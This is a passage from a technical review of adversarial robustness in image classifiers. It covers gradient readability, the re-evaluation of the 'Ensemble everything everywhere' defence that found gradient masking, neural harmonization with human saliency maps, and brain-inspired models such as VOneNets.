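Here u is random noise and u_off is its off-manifold part. For very small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately the dot product of the gradient and u. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the mean square of this product is σ²‖∇f(x)‖², or σ²‖∇_off f(x)‖² when only the off-manifold part is added. The σ² cancels, so the two ratios are equal. A model whose output barely changes under very small off-manifold noise, compared with the full noise, must therefore have a gradient that lies almost entirely along the manifold.

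Gradients that lie along the manifold don't necessarily look meaningful, because changing the background of an image also produces a natural image. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the signal, the parts of the image that carry information about the class, from the distractor, which carries none. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one based on the true probability of every image in each class, lie only in the signal. They conjecture that a classifier's gradients look meaningful exactly when they lie only in the signal. Some datasets have no distractor, for instance when backgrounds also give clues about the class.

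Robust training does not distinguish between directions, yet it affects them differently. A penalty on the squared size of the gradient splits into two parts:

λ‖∇f(x)‖² = λ‖∇_on f(x)‖² + λ‖∇_off f(x)‖²

Off-manifold sensitivity should fall first, because reducing it doesn't lower accuracy on photographs. The network needs on-manifold sensitivity to tell a cat from a dog, so reducing that makes it less accurate.

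To check this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods at increasing strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and measured how closely each network's gradients resembled the score from a diffusion model. As training became more strongly robust, the networks passed through three regimes:

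- **Weak robustness:** the network is accurate but reacts more to off-manifold noise, and its gradients are not readable.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness:** off-manifold sensitivity has dropped below on-manifold sensitivity, which has barely changed. The network is still accurate, and its gradients are at their most readable.
- **Excessive robustness:** on-manifold sensitivity falls as well, accuracy drops steeply and the gradients become less readable.

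Readability therefore peaks at an intermediate strength, and two equally readable models may differ greatly in robustness.

Researchers still use this explanation, although Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on it to build a perceptual distance from robust networks. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) offers it as one reason more robust models leak more recognisable reconstructions of their training data.

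### What the gradient at a photograph leaves open

The two ratios are equal only in the limit as the noise shrinks towards zero. Srinivas and colleagues note that extending this result to larger noise requires assumptions about how sharply the manifold curves. Ganz and colleagues' loss is similarly limited, because it constrains the slope of each logit only at the training images.

An example shows how much this leaves open. Let t be the size of a perturbation in one fixed direction, in steps of 1/255, and let m(t) be the correct logit minus its closest rival. The model fails when m reaches zero. Consider two models:

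- Model A has m(t) = 2 − 0.1t and fails at t = 20.
- Model B has m(t) = 2 − 0.1t − 0.05t² and fails at t = 5.4.

Both classifiers have the same margin and slope at the photograph, so we cannot distinguish them by the gradient there, but the second fails under perturbations well below the usual limit of 8/255.

The cosine also ignores the gradient's length. If model A's slope were ten times as steep, the model would fail at t = 2, but a picture of its gradient would look the same.

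Robustness to random noise is another weak guarantee. If every pixel value changes by ε in a random direction, the typical change in the output is ε times the gradient's L2 norm. An attacker who chooses each direction to match the gradient changes the output by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which can be up to √3,072 (about 55) times as much on a CIFAR-10 image.

A gradient can even show a picture that has nothing to do with the model's decisions. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function h(x) to every logit changes none of the probabilities:

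exp(z_i + h) / Σ exp(z_j + h) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

Adding the same function h(x) to every logit leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, but it adds ∇h(x) to every logit's gradient, and that term could look like anything. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so its gradient doesn't change. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce such a term, but training with a loss that rewards readable logit gradients might.

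### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, started from what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis: a model whose adversarial attacks typically look meaningful to people will also be robust. They designed a classifier accordingly, partly inspired by the small, constant movements of the human eye. It works as follows:

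1. Make four versions of a 32 by 32 pixel image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adding random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour.
2. Enlarge them all to full size and stack them into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three.
3. Fine-tune a large network, ResNet-152, to classify the whole stack at once.
4. Attach a simple classifier to each internal layer, so that every layer gives its own answer.
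5. Combine the answers with a voting rule, CrossMax.

The last two steps rely on the observation that when an attack made an ordinary network's final layer classify a dog as a car, most earlier layers still responded as if to a dog. CrossMax is meant to keep a few fooled layers from determining the result. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores, subtracts the highest remaining score for each class, and then uses the third-highest score for each class instead of the average.

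Attacks on this classifier produced recognisable changes, and maximising the score for a class from a blank image produced features of that class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also obtained recognisable pictures by attacking conventionally trained classifiers, building each perturbation as a sum of patterns at several resolutions. Perturbations of this form were enough to make the results recognisable, even without a robust classifier.

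The best version without adversarial training combined three such models and reached 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best leaderboard results at the time were 73.7% and 42.7%. The CIFAR-10 result came from 128 images, so chance could have shifted it by several points.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier with the released code and attacked it more thoroughly, using 100 test images from each dataset. They did not test the larger and adversarially trained versions because the code for those was not public. The table shows the claimed accuracies and the new measurements.

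| Model and attack at L∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed: three models combined, AutoAttack | 71.9 | 48.2 |
| Claimed: the same with adversarial training, AutoAttack | 78.1 | 51.3 |
| Released version, no attack | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| Released version, AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Released version, PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
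| The same, averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with further refinements | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result from two separate attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The gap was due to gradient masking. The random noise and shifts made the loss surface so spiky that a single gradient was a poor guide to the next attack step. CrossMax further obscured the useful directions, although Fort and Lakshminarayanan had thought this very unlikely. When Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on a copy of the model that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then applied them to the original model, its accuracy dropped sharply.

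They also ran a check that could have revealed the problem earlier. They altered the model so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. It found one for only 60% of the images.

The first version of the re-evaluation, *Gradient masking all-at-once*, reported robust accuracy near zero, but its attack contained an error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's perturbation from the previous result instead of from the original image, so the total could reach 160/255, twenty times the stated budget. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table uses their corrected figures. A second team independently developed an attack that gave similar results, 13.8% and 15.9%.

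In his reply, Fort reported that a stronger version of the model reached a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under correctly limited attacks. That is higher than 13.6% but less than half the accuracy originally claimed.

He also argued that some attacks that fooled the model fooled people too. At a lecture, he showed the audience images of a house that the model had mistaken for a road and a sea that it had mistaken for a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose the model's answers. If this were typical, people could foresee many of the model's errors, but two selected images cannot show how common it is. Some of the adversarial perturbations that Zhang and colleagues display are readable, such as one that turns a cat into a dog, but others are not.

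Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier example, ME-Net, a defence with readable gradients that also proved only slightly robust under stronger attacks. They conclude that arguments from interpretability are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

### Ranking models by gradient structure

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, propose using gradients to assess robustness without attacking the model at all. Their measure, structural gradient alignment, checks whether a model is most sensitive where the image itself has structure:

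1. Give the model a few unlabelled photographs, usually ten, and compute the gradient of the loss for its own answer to each.
2. Reduce the gradient to its signs, smooth it and mark the strongest edges. Smooth the photograph and mark its edges in the same way.
3. Measure how far the two edge maps, A and B, overlap, for example with 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).
4. Average the result over the photographs.

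They scored 38 models, including ordinary classifiers and systems that answer questions about pictures. For every pair of models within a group, they checked whether the model with the higher score was also more robust under 50-step PGD. The two methods agreed on 83.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 74.3% for the best competing method. Agreement was 96% to 97% for classifiers tested with L2 attacks, but only 70% to 76% for the question-answering systems. Shuffling the positions within each gradient lowered average agreement to 62.1%, so the spatial pattern carries information about robustness.

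The method ranked 14 classifiers in about 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took over five hours to test one of them on 1,000 images.

With the best settings for each set of photographs, agreement rose to 97.8%, but this figure means little because Wang and colleagues searched 4,608 combinations of settings. The smallest group had only five models, which can be ordered in just 120 ways, so a close match could arise by chance. No choice of photographs removed the disagreement over one model, which PGD ranked first of seven vision-language models and the gradient score usually ranked fifth.

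The more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues judged their score by how well it reproduced rankings from PGD and AutoAttack, which can overestimate robustness. For "Ensemble everything everywhere", AutoAttack measured 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the true figure was at most 11%. A score that agreed with AutoAttack about that model would have been wrong, so high agreement cannot show that the score detects gradient masking. Researchers could test whether it does by applying it to defences that looked robust until a stronger attack broke them.

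A developer might also train a model to do well on Wang and colleagues' score. They suggest that this could make the model more robust, and the results for gradient training partly support them. But the transformer that Ganz and colleagues trained towards one reference image per class kept only 0.2% accuracy at 8/255. Wang and colleagues recommend their score only as a first screening before full attacks, and say it does not guarantee security.

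Among models built by established methods, the one with better-structured gradients is usually more robust. Gradient structure is much weaker evidence of robustness in a new kind of defence, because random inputs, a voting rule or a training loss can make gradients readable without making the model robust, or the reverse.

Unreadable pictures are not conclusive either, since following the gradients of Wong and colleagues' partly robust network can produce images that look like static.

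Readable gradients help people predict what a very large targeted attack will add to an image. If the attack targets "dog", they can expect a muzzle and ears to appear. At 8/255, where people usually still see the original class, they cannot tell from the picture whether the attack will succeed.

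## Classifiers trained on human saliency maps

A network's gradients can look meaningful to people without falling on the parts of a picture that people use to recognise the object. The neural harmonizer therefore trains a classifier to be most sensitive where human saliency maps have the most weight. Attacks on the trained network fall more on those parts and need larger perturbations to succeed. But in the main test, attacks still fooled every harmonized network on every image, and a harmonized ResNet-50 withstood perturbations only 61% as large as those an adversarially trained ResNet-50 withstood. The researchers expected such attacks to affect people too, which would make them less useful to an attacker, but did not show anyone the attacked images.

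### From clicks to maps

The human maps come from two similar online games, ClickMe and Clicktionary. In both, the parts of a picture that a player clicks on appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible. Each pixel's value in the map is the probability that a player clicked on it.

Clicktionary, in which the partner is another person, produced maps for 200 images. ClickMe, in which the partner is the convolutional network VGG16, produced 196,499. Fel and colleagues consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable, but only ClickMe has enough maps for training. ClickMe players may also learn what helps VGG16 in particular, so its maps may include features that people don't need. For objects other than animals, the maps tend to highlight the parts that make the object usable, such as the spade of a shovel.

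Fel and colleagues measured how well people agree by repeatedly splitting the ClickMe players into two random halves and comparing the halves' maps. The average rank correlation was 0.66. They use this as a noise ceiling, the best match that disagreement among people allows. They divide each network's correlation with the human maps by 0.66, so a network that scores 100% matches people as well as people match each other.

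The best of 84 existing networks scored 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy, 85.8%, scored only 22%. The average of all ClickMe maps, which puts most weight near the centre of the image, matched individual maps better than half of the networks did. A network can therefore score fairly well just by being sensitive to the middle of the image.

### The harmonizer loss

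Fel and colleagues wanted a method that would work with any differentiable network without making it less accurate. For each picture with a human map, training lowers this loss:

λ₁ · Σ over levels i of ‖z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(φ))⁺‖₂ + cross-entropy + λ₂ · Σ θ²

Here g is the network's gradient map, φ the human map and θ the network's weights. The loss has these parts:

- **P_i** gives level i of a Gaussian pyramid. Level 1 is the full-size map, and each further level is a blurred, smaller copy of the one before, so the network has to match both the details and the rough layout.
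- **z** subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Without this step, gradients and click probabilities would have incomparable scales.
- **The plus sign** sets negative values to zero, leaving only the regions with more weight than average.
- **The other two terms** are the ordinary cross-entropy loss and weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ control the strength of the human-map term and the weight decay. Most ImageNet images have no human map and contribute only to the classification loss.

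Standardising the maps makes training easier but discards information that matters for robustness. Suppose a picture has four equal regions and the human map gives the face 0.5 and the others 0.1 each. Standardising the map and setting negative values to zero turns it into (1.73, 0, 0, 0). The table shows the effect of the same steps on four possible gradient maps.

| Gradient at face, body, left background, right background | After standardising and removing negatives | Distance from the human map |
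|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 1.73, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 60, 20, 20, 20 | 1.73, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2.1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.73, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 1.73 | 2.45 |

The loss penalises only the last network, which is most sensitive to the background. The network in the second row is ten times as sensitive as the first, so an attacker could probably fool it with a much smaller change. The network in the third row is almost as sensitive to the background as to the face. Blurring and shrinking the maps does not help to tell these networks apart, because a uniform increase in sensitivity remains uniform afterwards.

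A perfect score on this part of the loss therefore does not guarantee that the network tolerates large perturbations or ignores the background. Only experiments can show whether tolerance improves. The human map also shows only that the face matters, not which changes would make it look less like a monkey's.

### Where people look and how they decide

Harmonization raised the alignment between a vision transformer's gradient maps and the ClickMe maps from 28.7% to 72.6%, and improved the model's ImageNet accuracy by 4%. Other networks gained less alignment. A ResNet-50 reached only 45.0%, the lowest of the 14 networks that Linsley and colleagues harmonized. Raising λ₁ from 1 to 10 increased the alignment of MaxViT Tiny, another transformer, from 45.3% to 59.0% and lowered its accuracy by half a point. ConvNeXt Tiny's alignment stayed between 71% and 75% whatever the value of λ₁.

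Fel and colleagues also compared how networks and people turn visible features into decisions. They recruited 199 people online and used the 200 Clicktionary images, half of which showed animals. Each image showed between 1% and 100% of its most important pixels against a scrambled background. Participants had 550 milliseconds to view the image and answer whether it contained an animal. The networks did the same task, and their answer counted as "animal" if the most probable of the 1,000 classes was an animal.

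The comparison measured how quickly accuracy rose as more of the object became visible. More accurate networks generally matched people less well, but harmonized networks, especially the transformer, were exceptions. The harmonizer loss contains no data on human decisions, so this is some evidence that matching where people look also makes a network's decisions more human-like. However, telling animals from other things is much easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, and none of the images contained an adversarial perturbation.

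### Attacks on 283 networks

Linsley and colleagues tested how harmonization affects adversarial examples. They compared 265 ready-made networks (127 convolutional networks, 123 vision transformers and 15 hybrids) with the 14 harmonized networks and four adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They used 1,000 ImageNet images with ClickMe maps, each from a different class. For each network and image, they used binary search to find the smallest budget between 0.001 and 10 at which a three-step L2 PGD attack succeeded. A network's perturbation tolerance is the average L2 distance between the original and altered images, and its adversarial alignment is the average rank correlation between the perturbations and the human maps.

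Among the networks tested, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have higher tolerance (a rank correlation of 0.70) but lower adversarial alignment (−0.53). EVA Giant, the most accurate network at 89.6%, was about as tolerant as the adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Its adversarial alignment was −0.15, so attacks mostly changed regions people consider unimportant. MixNet-L, with 79.0% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38. Vision transformers were more tolerant than convolutional networks, but attacks on convolutional networks were better aligned with the human maps.

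Linsley and colleagues conclude that larger models give valuable protection against small perturbations, but part of the rise in tolerance may come from how they measured it. They gave each network images at its own input size, and the version of EVA Giant they tested takes 336 by 336 pixels instead of the more common 224 by 224. Enlarging an image and its perturbation from 224 to 336 pixels per side makes the perturbation's L2 size 1.5 times as large, though the perturbation looks the same.

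Pictures that a network mislabels before any perturbation may also affect its average tolerance. The published algorithm compares the network's answer with the picture's label and has no step that excludes these pictures. If the test included them, the search would record a distance near zero for each one. A network with 90% accuracy would then have an average tolerance about 29% higher than one with 70% accuracy, even if both withstood equally large perturbations on the pictures they labeled correctly.

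Other results also suggest that scale protects networks less than these figures imply. For instance, the large ordinary network that Kaufmann and colleagues tested labelled no images correctly under an L∞ attack at 4/255. A three-step attack may be too weak to show how fragile large networks are.

### What harmonization added

Attacks on harmonized networks were better aligned with the human maps than attacks on any other network. The difference from the best-aligned ordinary network was about half a standard deviation (t = 15.63 over 1,000 images). In Linsley and colleagues' examples, an attack on a harmonized network distorts a monkey's face and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Attacks on the other networks, including the adversarially trained ones, change the surroundings at least as much as the object.

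This result follows partly from the training. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and the harmonizer trains a closely related gradient to be largest where people look. A short attack therefore tends to change those places first, even if a smaller perturbation elsewhere would also fool the network. However, the test pictures came from ImageNet's validation set, so the networks had learned a rule that carries over to new pictures.

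Rank correlation also doesn't measure how much of the perturbation falls on the important region. Suppose the face covers a tenth of the picture and the human map has one value there and a lower one everywhere else. A perturbation that changes each pixel value by 1.1 units on the face and 1.0 elsewhere would have a perfect rank correlation with this map, but 88% of its squared L2 norm would lie outside the face.

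In the central comparison, a harmonized ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 14.69 and an adversarially trained one had 23.95, but the harmonized network was about 14 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. If these averages include images that the networks mislabelled before any attack, dividing by accuracy gives tolerances of about 19 for the harmonized network and 38 for the other, so harmonization would give only half the tolerance of adversarial training.

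A fairer comparison would use networks with the same accuracy. The four adversarially trained networks had L∞ training budgets from 0.001 to 0.1, and Linsley and colleagues do not say which of them had the tolerance of 23.95. Training with a smaller budget usually reduces accuracy less but also gives less robustness. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a smaller budget than the one they chose may match the harmonized ResNet-50 in both accuracy and robustness.

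Every attack succeeded on every network and image because the search raises the budget until the attack works, so this success rate doesn't show that the networks lacked robustness. Average tolerance can't be converted into robust accuracy either. For example, a network that fails at a budget of 15 on every image has the same average tolerance as one that fails at 1 on half the images and at 29 on the rest. At a budget of 5, an attacker would fool the first network on no images and the second on half.

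The same group (Feng, Linsley and colleagues) presented a later version of the study, *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, at a workshop in 2025. They describe tolerance as a minimum-norm measure, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a network's decision. They report that adversarial training and harmonization both significantly increase tolerance and alignment with the features people use, but that only harmonized networks keep their ImageNet accuracy. So adversarial training also makes attacks more human-aligned, even though it uses no data about where people look.

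### How large the perturbations were

The scale of the tolerance figures is puzzling. PGD never moves an image further than the current budget, and the largest budget in the search was 10, so average distances of 14.69 and 23.95 are impossible if budgets and distances have the same units. Linsley and colleagues give no units for either.

The table converts the two figures to the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale under three possible explanations. The last column shows the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture.

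| Possible explanation | Harmonized, L2 size | Adversarially trained, L2 size | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances use pixel values from 0 to 255 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04/255 and 0.06/255 |
| Distances use preprocessed pixel values | 3.3 | 5.4 | 2.2/255 and 3.5/255 |
| Distances use values from 0 to 1, and the search went beyond 10 | 14.7 | 24.0 | 9.7/255 and 15.7/255 |

The first explanation is unlikely. Linsley and colleagues mention limiting the attacked images to the range from 0 to 255, but changes of a small fraction of one step on that scale would be invisible, and they describe attacks on the most tolerant large networks as often visible. Those networks have a tolerance similar to that of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s.

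The second fits their statement that they preprocessed the pictures before attacking them. Standard preprocessing divides pixel values on the 0-to-1 scale by about 0.225, which makes distances more than four times as large. On that reading, the harmonized ResNet-50 would be slightly above the usual L2 budget of 3 for ImageNet, and the adversarially trained one well above it. But some networks use a different divisor, such as 0.5, which would make the recorded size of the same perturbation less than half as large. Differences between networks could therefore partly reflect their preprocessing.

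If both ResNet-50s used the same preprocessing, the ratio between them holds under all three explanations. It is much less clear whether people would see the perturbations, which matters for the claim that attacks on harmonized networks will also affect people.

The true tolerance may also be lower than any of these conversions imply, because three steps of PGD can easily miss smaller adversarial examples. Linsley and colleagues checked their results on 50 convolutional networks, 50 transformers and 100 images with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a slower method that searches for very small perturbations. Across networks, the two attacks' results had a rank correlation of 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for adversarial alignment. The attacks rank networks similarly, but this doesn't show how much smaller the Carlini-Wagner perturbations were, because the correlation would be the same if they were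 all half as large.

The Carlini-Wagner attack also uses gradients, so this check does not rule out gradient masking. Masking is a particular concern here because the harmonizer changes gradients directly. A gradient-free attack, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack, would give more independent evidence.

### Whether people would be fooled too

Linsley and colleagues argue that attacks on harmonized networks are "more likely to be rendered ineffective" because they will affect people in similar ways. An attacker usually wants an image that a person would label one way and the machine another, and that disagreement disappears if the perturbation changes both answers. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Feng and colleagues do not repeat this prediction and conclude only that this kind of training can partly reduce vulnerability.

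Neither tolerance nor adversarial alignment tests the prediction. Suppose an attack changes a monkey's face until the network classifies the picture as a dog. Someone looking at the picture might see a monkey with a smudged face, be unable to tell what the animal is, or see a dog. The perturbation could be equally large and equally well aligned with the human saliency map in each case. But a viewer makes the same mistake as the network only if they see a dog, and the attack still succeeds against the network if people see a monkey.

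Saliency maps come from unaltered pictures, so they cannot distinguish between these outcomes. Fel and colleagues' experiment with partly hidden objects comes closer, because it shows how people decide with less information than usual. But the experiment only removes information, whereas an attack can add misleading information. Linsley and colleagues cite studies in which attacks on ordinary networks also influenced people who saw the images briefly, but they also cite studies that attribute such similarities between people and networks to the choice of images and experimental design.

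Better evidence that people notice perturbations of this size comes from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025). Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people bird photographs, some perturbed at L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and asked whether each had been altered. Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but most noticed those at 4/255, and over 80% noticed those at 8/255.

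If the second explanation in the table is correct, attacks on the harmonized ResNet-50 that spread over the whole picture change a typical pixel value by about 2/255, which many people would miss. An attack of the same L2 size concentrated on a tenth of the picture can change a typical pixel there by about 7/255, which most people would probably notice. Harmonization could therefore help people detect an attack even if the attack does not fool them. However, Redgrave and Czajka did not ask participants which bird they saw, so their results do not show whether the perturbations changed how anyone identified the bird.

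### Other uses of human annotations

Redgrave and Czajka's own training method uses human annotations differently. During adversarial training, they perturb only the pixels outside the region annotated as important. This lets the network learn fine details of the object that ordinary adversarial training would teach it to ignore. At test time, the attacker can change any pixel, including those in the important region.

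The method was tested on pictures of 200 bird species, using outlines of the birds that people had drawn. A second version used masks computed from a network's gradients, which sometimes included background objects such as a hummingbird feeder. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack. The PART method does nearly the opposite, reducing the training perturbations outside the regions that matter to the network. The last column is calculated from the clean accuracy and the accuracy at 2/255.

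| Training | Clean (%) | 1/255 (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | Correctly labelled images broken at 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 34.6 | 27.8 | 22.2 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 36 |
| Adversarial, FAT | 53.2 | 44.0 | 35.3 | 20.9 | 5.6 | 34 |
| PART | 46.7 | 38.0 | 30.1 | 17.5 | 4.2 | 36 |
| Human outlines | 52.3 | 42.7 | 33.7 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 35 |
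| Masks from a network | 57.2 | 44.0 | 31.7 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 45 |

Training with human outlines produced a much more accurate network than standard adversarial training did, but both networks lost about the same share of their correct answers under attack. FAT, which uses no location information, did slightly better at every budget. PART also lost a similar share, although it concentrates the training perturbations on important regions instead of avoiding them. These results give little reason to think that information about the bird's location makes a network more robust.

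The classifier trained with human outlines was 5.0% accurate under attack at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 1.6% for the one trained with the network's masks. But the outlines cover the whole bird, while a ClickMe map gives different weights to the bird's parts, so the comparison supports excluding the background more than copying human attention.

Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, used boxes and outlines drawn by annotators as a low-compute substitute for adversarial perturbations. Early in training, they randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8/255. They gradually replaced these random changes with a fixed pattern that lowers values inside the object's box or outline and raises them outside it.

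On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small pictures, training with human saliency maps raised accuracy under five-step PGD at 1/255 from 1.0% to 9.8%. Training with random noise alone reached 9.5%, and at 3/255 both methods had 0.8% accuracy. On pictures of 17 kinds of flower, the maps had a slightly larger advantage over noise, with 38.9% accuracy at 3/255 compared with 36.2%. Combining the maps with ordinary PGD training raised accuracy at 3/255 from 70.3% to 75.0%, but noise alone achieved about half of that gain.

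The noise control shows that a method can appear to benefit from human annotations when most of the gain comes from something else. Linsley and colleagues trained some control networks without the harmonizer term, which shows the effect of adding the term but not whether the human maps have to be correct. Researchers could test this by training networks towards the average ClickMe map or towards maps from other pictures. If these networks became as tolerant of perturbations as the harmonized ones, the gain would come from smoother or more central gradients and not from the features people use.

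No one appears to have published results for harmonized networks under AutoAttack, or under warping, fog and other attacks that pixel norms describe poorly. Hoak and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 118 networks, none of them harmonized, to compare robustness with many measures of human-likeness. Measuring harmonized networks' robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets would allow a direct comparison with the best adversarial training.

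Researchers could test the predictability argument more directly by using the human maps to mark the monkey's face and letting PGD change only the pixels outside it. If a small perturbation of the background still fools a harmonized network, the network depends on features that people do not use, even if unrestricted attacks usually change the face. If only very large background changes succeed, people would have good reason to expect attacks on the face, though they would still not know which label the network would give.

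## Classifiers made more like the brain by other means

Besides using human saliency maps, researchers have put a simulated visual cortex in front of a classifier, trained networks to imitate brain recordings or human judgements of similarity, and trained them first on blurred, faded images like those a baby sees. Several of these methods make networks more robust than ordinary training does, but some of the largest gains appeared under attacks far weaker than the usual ones. At the standard CIFAR-10 attack budget, a network with a simulated cortex kept only 9.5% accuracy. Across many models, overall similarity to the brain predicts robustness only weakly.

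### Brain-likeness and robustness across 118 models

Brain-Score is a software library that compares image models with biological vision. Hoak and colleagues used its 106 benchmarks to find out whether more human-like models are harder to attack. The benchmarks fall into three groups:

- **Neural** benchmarks compare activity inside a network with recordings from the visual cortex of primates.
- **Behavioural** benchmarks check whether a network responds as people do in object-recognition experiments.
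- **Engineering** benchmarks measure accuracy on difficult pictures, such as those with low contrast.

For each of the 118 models, they averaged the scores within each group and compared the averages with ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack. Neural scores explained at most 13% of the variance in robust accuracy, behavioural scores 7.1% and engineering scores 27%. The neural relation was statistically significant at all three budgets tested, but the behavioural one only at the smallest. Predicting a model's robust accuracy from its neural score would reduce the typical error by only about 7% compared with always guessing the average.

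The L∞ budgets were 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, so even the largest was a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. At 1/255, a red value of 120 can change only to 119 or 121. At 0.25/255, it can change by only a quarter of a step, and saving the picture in an ordinary image file would round the change away. Hoak and colleagues chose small budgets so that the models' accuracies would differ, because stronger attacks tend to reduce ordinary networks' accuracy to 0%. Their results are therefore little evidence of how robust the models are at 4/255.

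Individual benchmarks varied widely in how they correlated with robust accuracy. On many behavioural benchmarks, models that responded more like people tended to have lower robust accuracy at the two larger budgets. The best predictors included recordings of how V1 and V2, two early areas of the visual cortex, respond to textures. They also included cue-conflict tests, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin.

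A model scores higher on the cue-conflict tests by answering according to shape, so the positive correlation links robustness to using shape. Hoak and colleagues conclude the opposite, that these benchmarks measure a preference for texture over shape. With 106 benchmarks and three budgets, about 16 of the 318 correlations would pass a 5% significance test by chance alone. Chance is a less likely explanation for the cue-conflict result because several of those tests agree.

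Standard neural benchmarks may also miss the weaknesses that attacks exploit. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that sensitivity to small adversarial perturbations distinguishes candidate models of the brain more sharply than how well they predict neural activity does. By this test, robustly trained networks resemble the brain more than standard ones do, though the brain may become robust in a different way.

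### A simulated visual cortex

Hoak and colleagues had planned to include seven more models, all of them VOneNets. Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced this design in 2020. It replaces the first layer of an ordinary network with a simulation of V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. As *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) and later tests describe it, the network works as follows:

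1. A bank of fixed filters responds to stripes of different widths and orientations. The filter settings follow measurements from macaque monkeys, and training doesn't change them.
2. Simple functions imitate how two types of V1 cell respond.
3. The network adds random noise to each response, with stronger responses getting more noise, as in real neurons.
4. An ordinary trainable network classifies the result.

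The noisy version of a filter's response z is z + N(0, |az + b|)/a, where N(0, v) is a random number with mean 0 and variance v. With the default values, a = 0.35 and b = 0.07, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.9 for a response of 1 and about 5.4 for a response of 10, so weak responses are mostly noise.

The 2020 study claimed that VOneNets resisted white-box attacks and common image corruptions without losing ImageNet accuracy, and it compared their robustness to that of adversarially trained networks. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) describes the finding more narrowly, as robustness to "small amounts of adversarial noise".

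AutoAttack would not run on the seven VOneNets. Hoak and colleagues blame altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated the networks' robustness. The attack's failure to run is weak evidence of overestimation, because it does not show that adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget.

Su and Kempe (2023) had already provided more direct evidence in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*. They built a small CIFAR-10 network with the VOneNet front end and attacked it with 20-step PGD at 8/255, averaging ten gradients at each step to reduce the effect of the noise. They also ran the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The last column of the table is calculated from the clean and PGD accuracies.

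| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Correctly labelled images that PGD breaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOneNet | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 | 84 |
| VOneNet without noise | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 99 |
| VOneNet with constant noise | 63.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 100 |
| Random filters with VOneNet's noise | 68.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 100 |
| Wavelet filters with constant noise | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 | 63 |
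| Adversarially trained network | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 | 46 |

VOneNet was slightly more robust than the ordinary version of the network, which had no robustness, but its accuracy under PGD was less than a third of the adversarially trained network's. According to Su and Kempe, VOneNet and the adversarially trained network had looked comparable in 2020 because the attacks were only one sixteenth of the standard strength.

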